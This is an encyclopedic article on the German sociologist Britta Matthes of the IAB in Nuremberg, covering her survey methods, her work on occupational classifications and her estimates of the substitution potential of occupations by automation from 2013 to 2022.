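# Britta Matthes: occupational research and the measurement of automation potential in Germany

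## Education and career: from life-course surveys to research on occupations

Britta Matthes is a German sociologist who heads the research unit "Occupations in the Transformation" at the Institute for Employment Research (IAB) in Nuremberg. She studies what people in different occupations do at work and how much of that work machines could do. Since 2013 she and her colleague Katharina Dengler, who now publishes as Katharina Grienberger, have calculated what they call the substitution potential of occupations. *Folgen des technologischen Wandels für den Arbeitsmarkt* (Grienberger, Matthes and Paulus 2024) defines it as the share of an occupation's core tasks that the computers or computer-controlled machines available at a given time could do fully automatically.

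The IAB publishes these figures in a web tool, the Job-Futuromat, where anyone can look up an occupation. Matthes's IAB staff profile, *Dr Britta Matthes*, lists an expert report on the subject that she and Dengler wrote in 2020 for the federal government's Third Gender Equality Report. It also lists the answers that she and four colleagues gave in February 2019 to a commission of the Bundestag, the German parliament, on vocational training in a digital economy. School-leavers and careers advisers have a more immediate use for such estimates, because changing occupation is harder in Germany than in many other countries.

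### The institute and the German *Beruf*

The Federal Employment Agency runs job placement, careers advice and unemployment insurance in Germany. The IAB, founded in 1967, is its research institute. According to the IAB's *Forschungs- und Arbeitsprogramm 2021* (2020), contributions fund its general labour market research, taxes fund its research on basic income support for jobseekers, and it also receives outside grants. In its annual report for 2019, the IAB counted the equivalent of 293 full-time staff. Its researchers can link the agency's administrative records to their own surveys, which few university departments could do on the same scale. They mainly advise the agency itself and the Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs. The IAB's place inside a government agency invites doubts about its independence, and it responds by pointing to its freedom of research and publication,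 which it considers necessary for giving critical advice.

The German word *Beruf* refers to an occupation for which people train, usually in a fixed course that ends with a certificate specific to that occupation. An apprentice typically spends about three years alternating between an employer and a vocational school, then takes an examination that firms across the country recognise. Employers can judge from the certificate roughly what an applicant can do in that occupation, but much less about what the applicant could do in a different one.

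Matthes's research group combined a sample of employment biographies with the IAB's survey of job vacancies, and compared occupations by how strictly rules govern the content of training and entry to the occupation. The IAB reported in 2019 that, other things being equal, stricter regulation makes it easier for employers and applicants to find each other but also makes workers less likely to move into a new job. If that is right, automation within a single occupation is a more serious problem in Germany than one would expect from the number of affected jobs, because the workers hold a credential that loses much of its value in other occupations.

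### Leipzig and Berlin

Matthes began studying sociology at the University of Leipzig in the last years of East Germany. The subject was then a small area within the university's section for "scientific communism", as she recalled in a portrait by Andrea Kargus in IAB-Forum (2014), the institute's magazine. After reunification, the authorities closed several degree programmes, including hers. Students occupied the university until it became clear that the closed subjects would be re-established in a new form. Matthes used the upheaval to take up biology as well. Kargus describes biology as her minor subject, while Matthes's profile lists a Diplom in sociology and a Magister artium in biology.

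In her Diplom thesis, Matthes asked why young women with children find it particularly hard to get off social assistance. She has remained interested in why women's and men's working lives diverge. In 2014 she told IAB-Forum that many women still choose occupations with low pay and poor prospects, and that she did not really understand why. She has published on the subject since 2009, when she and Wolfgang Biersack wrote about "women's jobs" and "men's jobs". In 2026 she and three colleagues published a study of the gap between men and women in the use of artificial intelligence.

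Matthes moved from Leipzig to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, where she was a doctoral student and research associate in the department for sociology and the study of the life course. Life-course researchers treat schooling, training, jobs and family events as one connected sequence, in which order and timing matter as much as the events themselves. Unemployment straight after an apprenticeship, for instance, may have quite different consequences from an equally long spell at forty. The Free University of Berlin awarded her a doctorate in sociology in December 2002. According to IAB-Forum, her interest in developing research methods dates from these years in Berlin.

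### Helping people remember their own lives

Life-course surveys need accurate dates, which most people remember poorly. An interview may ask a fifty-year-old for the month in which each school, course, job and period without work began and ended. Respondents forget short episodes, merge two similar jobs, or misdate an event by a year. Statistical models of working lives depend on durations, so a wrong starting date can make a direct move between jobs look like several months of unemployment.

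Standardised questionnaires make answers easier to compare, but people remember better when they can tell their stories freely. Reimer and Matthes (2007), in *Collecting event histories with TrueTales*, describe techniques that help respondents remember while keeping the interview standardised. In the same year, Matthes, Reimer and Künster published a companion article in German on tools that support respondents' memory during computer-aided interviews.

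The best-known aid in this field is the event history calendar, a grid with time along one side and areas of life, such as education, work and family, along the other. A respondent who cannot date a job may know that it started soon after a move or the birth of a child, and can use the grid to work out roughly when that was. The grid also shows gaps and overlaps. In a paper that first appeared in 2009, Drasch and Matthes combined such a calendar with "modularized self-reports", in which the interview covers one area of life at a time. Going through all the jobs in order helps the respondent stay focused, but the answers can place a training course and a full-time job in the same months. Putting the modules side by side on a common calendar shows such conflicts during the interview, when the respondent can still resolve them.

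Further training is especially hard to measure in surveys, because respondents may barely remember a course that lasted two days. Matthes, Dürnberger and Drasch studied this problem in a cognitive pretest, a small trial in which researchers probe how people arrive at their answers. They tested context-aided questions, which place the course within the respondent's circumstances at the time.

In repeated surveys, if the interviewer asks for everything afresh, people describe the same job in different words and seem to have changed occupation between interviews. Trahms, Matthes and Ruland (2016) explained why and how their survey used "proactive dependent interviewing", in which the interviewer reads back what the person reported last time and continues from there. This removes many false changes, but it can also carry an old mistake forward if the respondent agrees too readily, and like any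 interviewing method it relies on memory. Administrative records also contain errors, and in 2014 Matthes, with Thomas Kruppe and Stefanie Unger, examined how well correction rules repair the information on education in them.

### ALWA and the National Educational Panel Study

Matthes joined the IAB in October 2005, at first in its research department for education and employment careers. There she helped design and carry out the survey "Arbeiten und Lernen im Wandel" (Working and Learning in a Changing World), or ALWA. It collected detailed life histories from more than 10,400 people, according to IAB-Forum, and tested the memory techniques on a large scale. Corinna Kleinert, Matthes and Marita Jacob published the survey's theory and design in 2008. Matthes and Annette Trahms published a codebook in 2010, whose English edition is 270 pages long.

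ALWA respondents described their jobs in their own words, and the team had to convert thousands of these descriptions into standard occupational codes. This task led directly to Matthes's later research on occupations. She and four co-authors, including Wiebke Paulus, described the coding process in a 2012 report. Matthes and Paulus later wrote about the German classification of occupations and about BERUFENET, the Federal Employment Agency's expert database of occupations.

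ALWA then became part of a much larger project, the National Educational Panel Study (NEPS), which follows education and the development of competences in Germany from early childhood to old age. NEPS chooses groups of people at different stages of life, called starting cohorts, and returns to them over the years. ALWA supplied the adult starting cohort, so the panel already had records of these people's earlier lives and could add new events as they occurred. Matthes described NEPS to IAB-Forum as an international showcase because it traces how competences develop together with education and work.

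By 2019 the adult study, which began as an inquiry into learning over the life course, was in its eleventh year, and the IAB had added questions about digitalisation. IAB researchers had also used NEPS data to compare participation in further training. Routine tasks, which a programmer could break into steps for a machine, are the easiest to replace. The IAB reported that employees with a high share of these tasks took part in training markedly less often than others, at every level of qualification.

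### "Berufliche Arbeitsmärkte"

Matthes later moved to a new research group, "Berufliche Arbeitsmärkte" (occupational labour markets). She became its head in June 2011, in an acting capacity until October 2014. The group's basic question was how occupations structure the labour market.

Matthes told IAB-Forum that occupations become an exciting subject once one drops the doctrine that training for a *Beruf* shapes every part of the German labour market equally. Specific knowledge of assured quality is necessary for some work but matters less elsewhere. She wanted to find out where an occupation is necessary for getting the work done and where the market runs on other principles. She regarded an occupation as a particular combination of tasks, and said that her group was in effect questioning the concept of *Beruf* for parts of the market. This also affects her later estimates, because a substitution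 potential for an occupation describes its workers well only if people with the same occupational title do broadly the same things. By her own argument, the *Beruf* matters more in some parts of the market than in others.

She deliberately mixed sociologists and economists in the group, and wanted a team "without disciplinary blinkers". The projects under way in 2014 reflected this mix. A sociological one examined whether employers care about occupational certificates, and for which occupations. The IAB's project list includes a study of this kind that used a factorial survey, in which researchers vary the certificates and experience of invented applicants and employers judge them. Another project examined whether changes since the 1980s in the tasks that women and men do could explain rising wage inequality. A third examined whether occupational boundaries affect how jobseekers are matched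 with vacancies across the whole economy.

The underlying problem was measurement. Matthes said researchers could describe current occupations well from current information, but had only surveys for the past. One idea was to use the Federal Employment Agency's old descriptions of occupations to work out which tasks made up each occupation in the 1980s and 1990s.

The annual report for 2019 lists nine members of the group, including Dengler. By then digitalisation had become a particular focus. The group had also given other researchers a data set, the "Berufepanel", which covers 2012 to 2017. It combines employment figures for each occupational group and requirement level (a grade based on the training the work normally demands) with indicators such as tasks, tools and substitution potentials. The IAB used it to show that employment had grown mainly in occupations with low or high median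 wages and hardly at all in the middle, a pattern economists call polarisation. Ranking occupations by wage cannot establish what caused this pattern, and technology is only one possible cause.

### "Occupations in the Transformation"

The group changed its name between late 2020 and late 2024. The IAB work programme of 12 November 2020 still uses the name "Berufliche Arbeitsmärkte". In it, the institute also announced plans to strengthen its research on occupations, partly in response to suggestions from the Wissenschaftsrat, the council that advises German governments on science. On 26 November 2024, ZEVEDI's podcast page *How Occupations are changing due to Digitality* introduced Matthes as head of "Occupations in the Transformation", or BiT from its German initials. Her IAB profile lists the same post in 2026. It is unclear whether the institute reorganised the group or mainly renamed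 it, but Florian Lehmer and Michael Stops, who were members in 2019, appear repeatedly among the unit's recent authors.

The research agenda has widened. According to an undated IAB job advertisement, *Researcher (f/m/d) with the Deputy Director and the research unit BiT*, the unit's central concern is how artificial intelligence affects employment, wages, occupations and employers' requirements. The researchers use administrative data and purpose-built surveys, and extract information from job advertisements with machine learning. The IAB's *Publications* page for the unit also lists studies of the shift to a greener economy and of commuting after home working spread.

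The programme still includes measuring automation potential. According to the IAB's *Projects*, an update of the substitution potentials for 2025 began in January 2026 and runs until March 2027. A separate project, due to end in April 2027, looks back over ten years to examine how far firms have realised the potentials that Matthes and Dengler calculated.

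## Classifying occupations and measuring their tasks

Counting workers by occupation requires deciding which job titles belong together. In the mid-2000s the Federal Employment Agency's central file of occupations held more than 300,000 search terms for about 10,000 occupations, including male and female forms, synonyms and some English and French titles. Employers, however, reported each worker's job to the social insurance system using one of only 334 three-digit codes from a 1988 classification. Studies of how often Germans changed occupation usually counted a change whenever this code, or its first two digits, changed.

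Matthes, Burkert and Biersack (2008), in *Berufssegmente*, showed that the occupational classification could misrepresent job changes. A groom who moved from a farm to a riding stable was recorded as changing occupation, although the work was almost identical, because the classification depended partly on the branch of the economy. Turners, planers and drillers each had their own code, but nearly all office work shared one, so a legal assistant could become a personnel clerk without any recorded change. Since men more often held the industrial jobs and women the office and service jobs, a finding that men changed occupation more often might only reflect the finer classification of men's work.

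### The occupational segments of 2008

Matthes and her co-authors regrouped the codes using the agency's judgements about which occupations could stand in for one another. Placement staff used these judgements when a jobseeker found no vacancy in a familiar occupation, or an employer found no applicant. The agency scored the fit between two occupations on a six-step scale. A score of 0.95 meant a worker could usually take over the whole job immediately, and 0.70 meant the worker could do parts of it after some preparation. The lowest score, 0.65, linked an occupation to related ones that needed less training. Any weaker link counted as zero.

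The average score across all pairs of occupations within a code measured how similar the occupations were. The code for turners covered 23 occupations, which makes 529 pairs, counting each occupation paired with itself. Their scores added up to 195.7, an average of 0.370. The average for office clerks was 0.144. The most mixed code, a residual group of 125 kinds of production engineer, averaged 0.019.

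A standard cluster analysis failed because so few pairs had any score that it produced almost as many clusters as codes. The researchers instead merged codes step by step, each time joining the two units with the strongest links, until the averages came close to 0.019. They merged a group further if its links to outside occupations were stronger than its internal links. They placed the few codes with no recorded links by hand, putting chimney sweeps, for example, among the security occupations. This produced 20 segments and a residual category.

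The segments were broad, but more even than the two-digit groups of the old classification, with averages that ranged from 0.008 to 0.029, compared with 0.007 to 0.350 for the two-digit groups. Matthes and colleagues also examined job changes in West German employment records from 1975 to 2004. In 19 of the 20 segments, most changes of occupation code stayed inside the segment, which was true of only 49 of the 83 two-digit groups. Part of this advantage comes from size, since more moves will stay inside 20 large groups than inside 83 small ones. The evenness of the segments is therefore the better argument for using them.

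The Federal Institute for Vocational Education and Training (BIBB) defined 54 occupational fields for labour market projections. BIBB discussed the fields in April 2008 with the IAB working group that Matthes led, and the two institutes agreed to use them in joint projections.

### KldB 2010

Matthes and her co-authors built the 2008 segments from the old occupational codes, so the segments had the same faults. The German Classification of Occupations 2010, or KldB 2010, replaced those codes. Paulus and Matthes (2013) explain in *The German Classification of Occupations 2010* that the old structure went back to the 1970s and reflected the jobs of the 1960s. The developers of the new classification ran a cluster analysis on the Federal Employment Agency's table of the skills and knowledge that each occupation requires. Experts on occupations then repeatedly checked the results.

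Each occupation has a five-digit code. The first digit gives one of 10 broad areas, and the following digits divide these into 37 main groups, 144 groups and 700 sub-groups according to the kind of expertise the work needs. The fifth digit gives the requirement level, which makes 1,286 types in all:

| Requirement level | Training the work normally demands |
|---|---|
| 1, unskilled | None, or a one-year course |
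| 2, skilled | At least two years of vocational training |
| 3, specialist | A master craftsman's or technician's qualification, or a bachelor's degree |
| 4, expert | A university degree of at least four years |

The level depends on what a job normally demands, regardless of the worker's qualifications. A graduate who stacks shelves counts as doing unskilled work if the job normally demands no more than that.

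The agency published this classification in 2011. Matthes's documented contribution was to explain it and make it usable, not to create it. The 2013 report describes its structure, explains how researchers can turn a survey answer into a code, and provides tables for converting codes to and from other classifications. It also repeats several criticisms of the old classification that she made in 2008.

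She then helped to regroup it. Ten areas were too few to represent the German labour market and differed too much in how alike their occupations were, while 37 main groups were too many for a readable table. Matthes, Meinken and Neuhauser (2015), in *Berufssektoren und Berufssegmente auf Grundlage der KldB 2010*, therefore combined the main groups into 14 occupational segments and five larger sectors. The agency's statistics department and Matthes's research group did this work together. The segments cover:

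- farming, forestry and gardening
- manufacturing
- technical manufacturing, such as machine building and electrical work
- construction
- food and hospitality
- health
- social and cultural services
- trade
- business management and organisation
- business services
- IT and natural sciences
- security
- transport and logistics
- cleaning

The authors combined main groups only as wholes, and in doubtful cases they went by the occupation with the most workers. Cooks, most of whom work in hotels and restaurants, are the largest occupation in the main group for making and processing food, so the whole group, including bakers and butchers, went into food and hospitality instead of manufacturing. These 14 segments share little with those of 2008 beyond the name and the general approach, and figures for the two sets are not comparable. Matthes's later results on automation use the newer set.

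### From occupations to tasks

KldB 2010 groups occupations by the expertise they need, which does not show how much of the work a machine could do. To measure that, researchers have to examine the tasks within each occupation. IAB researchers argued in 1972 that any study of how workers move between occupations, or replace one another, must start from individual activities. In IAB-Forum, Matthes likewise describes an occupation as a combination of tasks.

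The theory behind her task research came from the United States. Economists had explained rising wage inequality by supposing that new technology makes highly skilled workers more productive and so raises demand for them. This did not fit later data, in which jobs with high and low educational requirements both grew while those in the middle declined. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane proposed that computers replace particular tasks, whatever the education of the person doing them. Under this task-based approach, a task is routine if it follows rules understood well enough to program. Bookkeeping and sorting were routine, while forming hypotheses and driving a lorry were not. Clerical and production workers in the middle of the wage range did most of the routine tasks, so their jobs declined.

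Economists still dispute how much of the inequality this explains. Competing explanations include weaker trade unions, the falling value of the American minimum wage and a slower expansion of education. In Germany, employment had polarised since the 1990s, but by 2014 nobody had shown that changing tasks had polarised wages too. Either they had not, or researchers were measuring tasks badly, which was one reason to look for a better measure.

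German researchers mostly follow Alexandra Spitz-Oener, who in 2006 sorted tasks into five types. The last column of the table below shows how Matthes and her colleagues later applied these types to requirements in the BERUFENET database.

| Task type | Examples from Spitz-Oener | Requirement in BERUFENET |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic non-routine | Researching, planning, designing | Planning the use of equipment |
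| Interactive non-routine | Negotiating, teaching, selling | Telephone enquiries |
| Cognitive routine | Calculating, bookkeeping, measuring | Maintaining product data |
| Manual routine | Operating and controlling machines | Hot vulcanising |
| Manual non-routine | Repairing, restoring, serving guests | Bricklaying |

There is no type for interactive routine tasks. In 2014 Matthes and her co-authors thought that such tasks hardly existed beyond giving out very simple information, such as train departure times, a judgement that chatbots have since made outdated.

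### Asking workers or using experts' descriptions

In 2014, Matthes published work on both main ways of measuring tasks. The first is to ask workers what they do. The existing German surveys, which began in 1979, were not designed for the task-based approach and often combined several activities in one item. One such item, "accommodating, serving, or caring", suits a nurse better than a waitress. In *Collecting information on job tasks*, Matthes, Christoph and colleagues (2014) wrote new questions for the adult survey of the National Educational Panel Study. They asked for facts where they could, so respondents said whether their job involved reading texts of at least one page, then five pages, then 25, rather than rating how much they read.

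Routine tasks were the hardest to ask about. Most people would call driving the same bus route every day routine because it is repetitive, even though computers could not do it at the time. What counts as routine in the theory also changes as technology improves, but a panel survey has to repeat the same questions. The researchers therefore asked about complexity, such as having to solve difficult problems or react to unforeseen situations, and about autonomy, both of which should make a job harder to automate. These measures describe the job well enough, but they are indirect because the researcher still has to assume what machines can do.

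The alternative is to use experts' descriptions of what an occupation normally requires, as Autor, Levy and Murnane had done with an American handbook of occupations. Dengler, Matthes and Paulus (2014), in *Berufliche Tasks auf dem deutschen Arbeitsmarkt*, did this for Germany. They argued, without rejecting surveys, that the two methods measure different things because workers describe their own jobs while experts describe the occupation.

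Surveys can show that people in the same occupation do different work, which is why Matthes and her survey co-authors thought them more promising in principle than expert descriptions. But some of the differences may arise because a coder assigned a respondent to the wrong occupation, and rare occupations have too few respondents. Experts cover practically every occupation and know what their descriptions are for, but they describe each occupation only once, as if everyone in it did the same work. They may also be slow to record changes, because training regulations or job advertisements often have to change first. Surveys pick up changes sooner, including some that do not last.

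### BERUFENET in 2014

BERUFENET is free to use online, and careers advisers and placement staff rely on it. In 2014 it described about 3,900 current "core occupations". An occupation qualified if regulated training led to it or if it mattered in the labour market, for instance because collective wage agreements used its title. Its database linked these occupations to about 8,000 requirements, meaning skills, fields of knowledge and other items useful for job placement.

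The list of requirements began in the 1980s as a set of keywords for computer-aided job placement. In 2003 a specialist publisher built it into the agency's new online placement system. The editors then kept it up to date using job advertisements, training courses and employers' searches, and checked about ten new requirements a month. Dengler and colleagues concluded that slow updating, a common complaint about the American databases, should not be a problem in Germany.

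The database separates core requirements, which are essential to an occupation and normally come from its training regulations, from further requirements, which may matter but are not essential. Knitting, for example, is a core requirement for a knitter but only a further requirement for someone who operates textile machines. Dengler and her co-authors used only the core requirements, which later reports call core tasks.

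Because the database grew out of placement work, its editors followed practical rules rather than a uniform scheme. Paulus and Matthes warned that the number and detail of the entries might differ systematically between occupations. The experts who built KldB 2010 could correct for such differences when they reviewed its groups, but this is harder in a method that only counts entries.

### How the researchers coded the tasks

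Three coders independently assigned a task type to each requirement on the list. They did not look up which occupations a requirement belonged to, so their ideas about an occupation could not influence the choice. They then discussed the entries they disagreed on and made their rules more precise. For instance, they classified any requirement containing "management" as analytic non-routine, except for managing post, which computers could already handle. Dengler and colleagues do not report how often the coders agreed before this discussion.

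When they doubted whether a requirement was routine, they researched whether a computer could perform it at the time. They left out entries that were not skills or knowledge, such as licences and groups of customers. They gave two types to a few entries that combined two activities. For example, "Mountain forest (care, management)" counted as manual non-routine for the care and analytic non-routine for the management.

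The next step was a simple count. For each occupation, the share of a task type is the number of core requirements of that type divided by the number of all core requirements. BERUFENET listed 14 for a cook in May 2014:

- working to recipes
- preparing side dishes
- preparing roasts
- purchasing
- garnishing
- preparing vegetables and salads
- costing
- making pastries and desserts
- making sauces and marinades
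- compiling menus
- preparing and arranging dishes
- making soups
- making starters
- receiving and checking deliveries

Each entry counts for one fourteenth, or about 7%. Spitz-Oener classifies calculating as a cognitive routine task and purchasing as an interactive non-routine one, so costing would add 7% to the first type and purchasing 7% to the second. Costing counts for 7% even if a cook spends all day at the stove and only ten minutes on costing. The shares also depend on how the editors group tasks. If they had combined soups, sauces and starters in one entry, only 12 entries would remain and costing would rise to about 8%. Food hygiene and developing recipes do not count, because BERUFENET lists them as further requirements.

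To get from single occupations to the larger groups of a classification, the researchers took an average weighted by employment:

*S*(*k*, *j*) = Σ *s*(*i*, *j*) × *N*(*i*) / *N*(*k*)

Here *s*(*i*, *j*) is the share of task type *j* in occupation *i*, *N*(*i*) is the number of people employed in that occupation, and *N*(*k*) is the number employed in group *k*. For example, if a group contains one occupation with 300 workers and a 50% share of manual routine tasks, and another with 100 workers and a 10% share, the group's share is 40%. The task type with the largest share became the group's main task type. Employment figures for 2012 existed only for the five-digit types of KldB 2010, so the researchers divided the workers in each of these types equally among its occupations. They considered this the best approximation available, but it gives a rare occupation as much weight as a common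 one of the same five-digit type.

### Why driving an underground train became routine

The coders' discussions showed that a requirement's task type can change over time. Driving an underground train had clearly been a manual non-routine task. In the years before 2014 it turned out that computers could do it, so the coders reclassified it as manual routine, although the work itself had not changed. Lorry driving remained non-routine, but Matthes and colleagues expected, based on the first driverless prototypes, that driving a road vehicle would also become routine.

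The published results do not entirely match this account. Rail-vehicle drivers still appear as 100% manual non-routine in a list of the occupational groups with the most extreme shares, and the researchers do not explain why. But the principle was important for later work, because if "routine" means that a computer can do the task now, the coding is valid only for a particular date and somebody has to repeat it. Matthes and Dengler did this in their later estimates by asking directly whether existing technology could carry out each task.

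### How plausible the results were

The researchers checked their measure mainly by asking whether the results made sense. University teachers' tasks were 72% analytic and the rest interactive, while doctors' tasks were 47% analytic and 51% interactive. Office and secretarial work was 57% cognitive routine, and driving road vehicles was 68% manual non-routine. This check can expose gross errors, but it cannot show that a share is accurate to within a few percentage points.

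Comparing task types across requirement levels was a more demanding test, because the theory predicts that routine work is concentrated in the middle. Dengler and colleagues found that the largest task type was manual non-routine in unskilled work (43%), cognitive routine in skilled work (34%) and analytic in expert work (61%), as expected. But the two routine types together made up 46% of unskilled work, 45% of skilled work, 34% of specialist work and 19% of expert work, so on this measure unskilled workers were as exposed to automation as skilled workers.

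The choice of classification also affected the results. Under the 1988 codes, manual routine was the most common main task type, at 32% of the three-digit groups, compared with 17% for analytic non-routine. Under KldB 2010, manual routine was the main type in 17% of groups and analytic non-routine in 33%. The occupations and their requirements were the same, but the old classification divided industrial and craft work into many more groups, so counting groups instead of workers made the economy look much more routine.

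## How the substitution potential is calculated and what it shows

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated that computer-controlled machines could replace 47% of employees in the United States within ten to twenty years. Together with machine-learning researchers, they judged whether each of 70 occupations was automatable as a whole, then used an algorithm to extend these judgements to about 700 occupations. Others soon applied the results to Germany. Carsten Brzeski and Inga Burk estimated that 59% of employees there could be replaced. Holger Bonin, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used a somewhat different method and estimated 42%.

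In *Folgen der Digitalisierung für die Arbeitswelt*, Dengler and Matthes (2015) made a far lower estimate directly from German data. They found that 15% of employees in 2013 worked in occupations in which computers could already do more than 70% of the tasks. They were also answering a different question, because they assessed tasks instead of whole occupations and considered only technology that already existed. In their view, technology experts usually overestimate the effects of new technology on work, so it made sense to establish what was already possible before speculating about the future.

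In the short report that accompanied the study, *In kaum einem Beruf ist der Mensch vollständig ersetzbar*, Dengler and Matthes also objected to applying American figures to Germany. The United States employs more graduates and managers, while Germany employs more clerks and craft workers. Most American high-school leavers work in jobs that need no formal training, whereas German apprenticeships and master craftsman's courses divide the middle of the labour market much more finely. Even occupations with the same name may involve different tasks in the two countries.

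The first estimate effectively measured routine work. Dengler and Matthes reused the 2014 coding of tasks, so the average potentials for 2013 match the combined shares of the two routine types almost exactly. They counted a task as automatable if a computer could do it by following programmable rules. By 2024 the researchers had dropped programmable rules from the definition and asked only whether a machine could do the task fully automatically. The change matters because a system that learns from examples can do tasks whose rules nobody could write down.

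### The calculation

Three coders independently research each of the more than 9,000 tasks in BERUFENET. They look for a computer-controlled machine or program that could do the task completely and automatically, and a prototype is not enough (IAB 2024). In the 2013 round, driving a road vehicle counted as not replaceable because self-driving cars and lorries were only partly autonomous and ran only in tests on certain routes. Care work also counted as not replaceable because care robots still had unsolved technical problems.

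The Federal Employment Agency's experts, not the coders, decide which tasks are core tasks, and they update the lists every year. The researchers then divide one count by the other for each of about 4,600 occupations:

Substitution potential = automatable core tasks ÷ all core tasks

If machines could do six of an occupation's ten core tasks, its substitution potential is 60%. If the experts then add four core tasks that no machine can do, the potential falls to 6 out of 14, or 43%, although machines can still do the same six tasks. The potential of cemetery workers fell in this way from 60% in 2019 to 44% in 2022, because the experts had added tasks such as trimming hedges and clearing snow.

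Kropp, Theuer and Fritzsche (2026), in *Strukturwandel in Thüringen*, a report from the IAB's regional research network, show how the figures for single occupations become averages for larger groups. Their example is a five-digit type of KldB 2010 that contains two kinds of typist:

| Occupation | Core task | Automatable in 2022? |
|---|---|---|
| Shorthand typist | Office and administrative work | Yes |
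| Shorthand typist | Shorthand at over 120 syllables a minute | Yes |
| Audio typist | Office and administrative work | Yes |
| Audio typist | Typing at up to 240 keystrokes a minute | No |
| Audio typist | Typing at over 240 keystrokes a minute | No |
| Audio typist | Typing from dictation | Yes |

The shorthand typist has a potential of 100% and the audio typist 50%, so their type gets the average, 75%, regardless of how many people work in each occupation. The researchers weight by employment only when they combine types into larger groups. The 42,172 typists make up about 1% of the 4.26 million employees in business management and organisation. The other 32 types in this segment average 69.35%, and including the typists raises the figure only to 69.41%.

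### The four rounds from 2013 to 2022

The researchers have repeated the calculation every three years, each time using the current technology, task lists and employment figures. The first four rows of the table show the average share of automatable core tasks at each requirement level. The last two rows show the number of employees in occupations with a potential above 70%, which the researchers call high.

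| | 2013 | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled | 46.0% | 58.2% | 58.9% | 57.1% |
| Skilled | 45.4% | 53.5% | 58.1% | 61.6% |
| Specialist | 33.4% | 40.3% | 44.6% | 49.7% |
| Expert | 18.8% | 24.3% | 26.1% | 35.8% |
| Share of employees in high-potential occupations | 15% | 25% | 34% | 38% |
| Number of these employees | 4.4 million | 7.9 million | 11.3 million | 13.0 million |

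The 2016 averages are the 2019 figures minus the changes reported in IAB's *Substituierbarkeitspotenziale nach Anforderungsniveau* (2021), so rounding may make them off by a tenth of a point. The employee figures cover only jobs subject to social insurance contributions, so they exclude civil servants and most self-employed people.

In the first round, the potential was at least as high for skilled work as for unskilled work. Dengler and Matthes explained that unskilled workers often do manual tasks that are hard to program. About 8% of employees worked in occupations with no automatable core tasks, including bus drivers, teachers, hairdressers and carers for the elderly. Only 0.4% worked in occupations with a potential of 100%, such as proofreading and hard coal processing. Even these occupations need not disappear, because somebody has to monitor, maintain and repair the machines.

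*Substitution potential of occupations* (Dengler and Matthes, 2018) reports that the potential rose most in transport and logistics between 2013 and 2016. It fell slightly in IT and the natural sciences, where the content of the work had changed considerably. By 2016, self-learning programs could inspect incoming goods and check applications. For 2019, the researchers added simulations that compare different designs, production plans or ways of financing a project.

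The pattern by requirement level changed between 2019 and 2022, when the potential rose more at higher levels. Expert occupations gained 9.7 percentage points, more than in the previous six years combined, but still had the lowest average. The IAB considers the potential of unskilled work roughly unchanged after allowing for a 2020 revision of KldB 2010. The revision moved some occupations from the skilled level to the unskilled and specialist levels, which makes the small decline in the figure for unskilled work misleading.

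The share of employees in high-potential occupations rose by only four percentage points in that round, compared with ten and nine in the two before. The smaller rise does not mean that technology advanced less, because many expert occupations had started so low that even a large increase left them well below 70%.

### Generative AI and the 2022 figures

The IAB attributes most of the new potential in 2022 to generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or program code. The potential of software developers rose by about 30 points because programs could now write code, and IT and the natural sciences gained more than any other occupational segment. Large increases also occurred in occupations that work with language, images or business data:

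| Occupation | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Radio and television announcer | 14% | 43% |
| Journalist, writer | 20% | 40% |
| Business graduate in industry | 46% | 69% |
| Hotel management assistant | 50% | 67% |
| Fashion designer | 50% | 88% |
| Composer | 0% | 25% |
| Stunt performer | 0% | 50% |

The substitution potential for voice actors who dub films reached 100%. But the average for the social and cultural services segment, which includes many of these occupations, hardly changed and was still only 13.5%, because most of the segment's employees work in education and social work. Manufacturing had the highest average, at 87.9%.

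Of the 4,316 occupations listed in both 2019 and 2022, 2,234 had the same potential in both years. More than 280 new occupations had joined the list, including machine-learning engineer and adviser on digital accessibility. About 40 had left it, mostly because their tasks had changed so much that they needed a new title. The researchers found that the overall rise in potentials came mostly from new technology and less from changes in occupations' tasks.

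For a single occupation, the two causes can be hard to separate. In 2013 the coders judged that a machine could do only one of a dental technician's seven core tasks, making wax models. In 2022 they judged the same seven tasks and considered all but implant work automatable. Dental laboratory assistant, with a potential of 100%, had also replaced orthodontic technician as the other occupation in the type. Together these changes raised the type's potential from 19.6% to 92.9%. Among specialists in IT user support, the potential fell from 52% to 28%. In 2013 this type contained two occupations, one with a potential of 75%. In 2022 it contained five, all between 27% and 30%, so the lower average does not necessarily mean that IT support had become harder to automate.

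### Weaknesses of the measure

Every core task still counts equally, as the cook's costing task did in 2014, because the IAB does not know how much time people spend on each. The potential is therefore a share of core tasks, not of working hours.

The researchers also consider only whether automation is technically possible. A task counts as automatable even if the machine costs more than the worker, the law forbids its use, or customers prefer something made by hand. Dengler and Matthes chose this limit because costs and laws can change while the technology stays the same. The limit is not always easy to apply. In 2015 they gave technical reasons for treating driving as not replaceable. The 2024 report mentions autonomous driving as an example of automation held back by legal rules, yet lorry drivers had a substitution potential of only 36% in the 2022 round.

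The measure counts a task as either fully replaceable or not replaceable at all, which is probably its most serious limitation when applied to generative AI. Computers can support managing or advising, for example, but in 2015 Dengler and Matthes did not count either as replaceable. If a program drafts most of a report and the employee corrects it, the potential does not rise, although the employee may now write three reports in the time one used to take. The 2,234 occupations with unchanged potentials may therefore include many in which AI has changed the work considerably. The measure also leaves out the work that automation creates. The IAB points out that people have to plan, install, train and maintain AI systems and check their results.

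Another problem is that a small coding change can move a whole occupation across the 70% threshold. An occupation in which machines could do seven of ten core tasks has a medium potential, because the researchers count only figures above 70% as high. If the coders reclassify one more task as automatable, everyone in the occupation moves into the high group. In the 2013 data, about 15% of employees were in that group. A 60% threshold would have raised the share to about 24%, and an 80% threshold would have lowered it to about 6%. Frey and Osborne also counted anything above 70% as high, but they estimated the probability that an occupation could be automated, whereas Dengler and Matthes measure a share of tasks. Nothing in particular happens to an occupation when that share passes 70%. The averages by requirement level do not depend on the threshold, so they are the safer guide to change over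 time.

Finally, the results depend on the coders' judgement. It is difficult to see why a machine could do all "office and administrative work" in 2022 but could not type at 240 keystrokes a minute. Typing appears as two entries, one for each speed, so this doubtful decision counts twice and halves the audio typist's potential. Using three coders reduces individual mistakes, but the 2024 report does not state how often they agreed. The coders also judge each task only once for all the occupations that share it. Kropp and colleagues concede that single decisions are open to criticism, and note that "packing" may mean different things in a sweet factory and a port.

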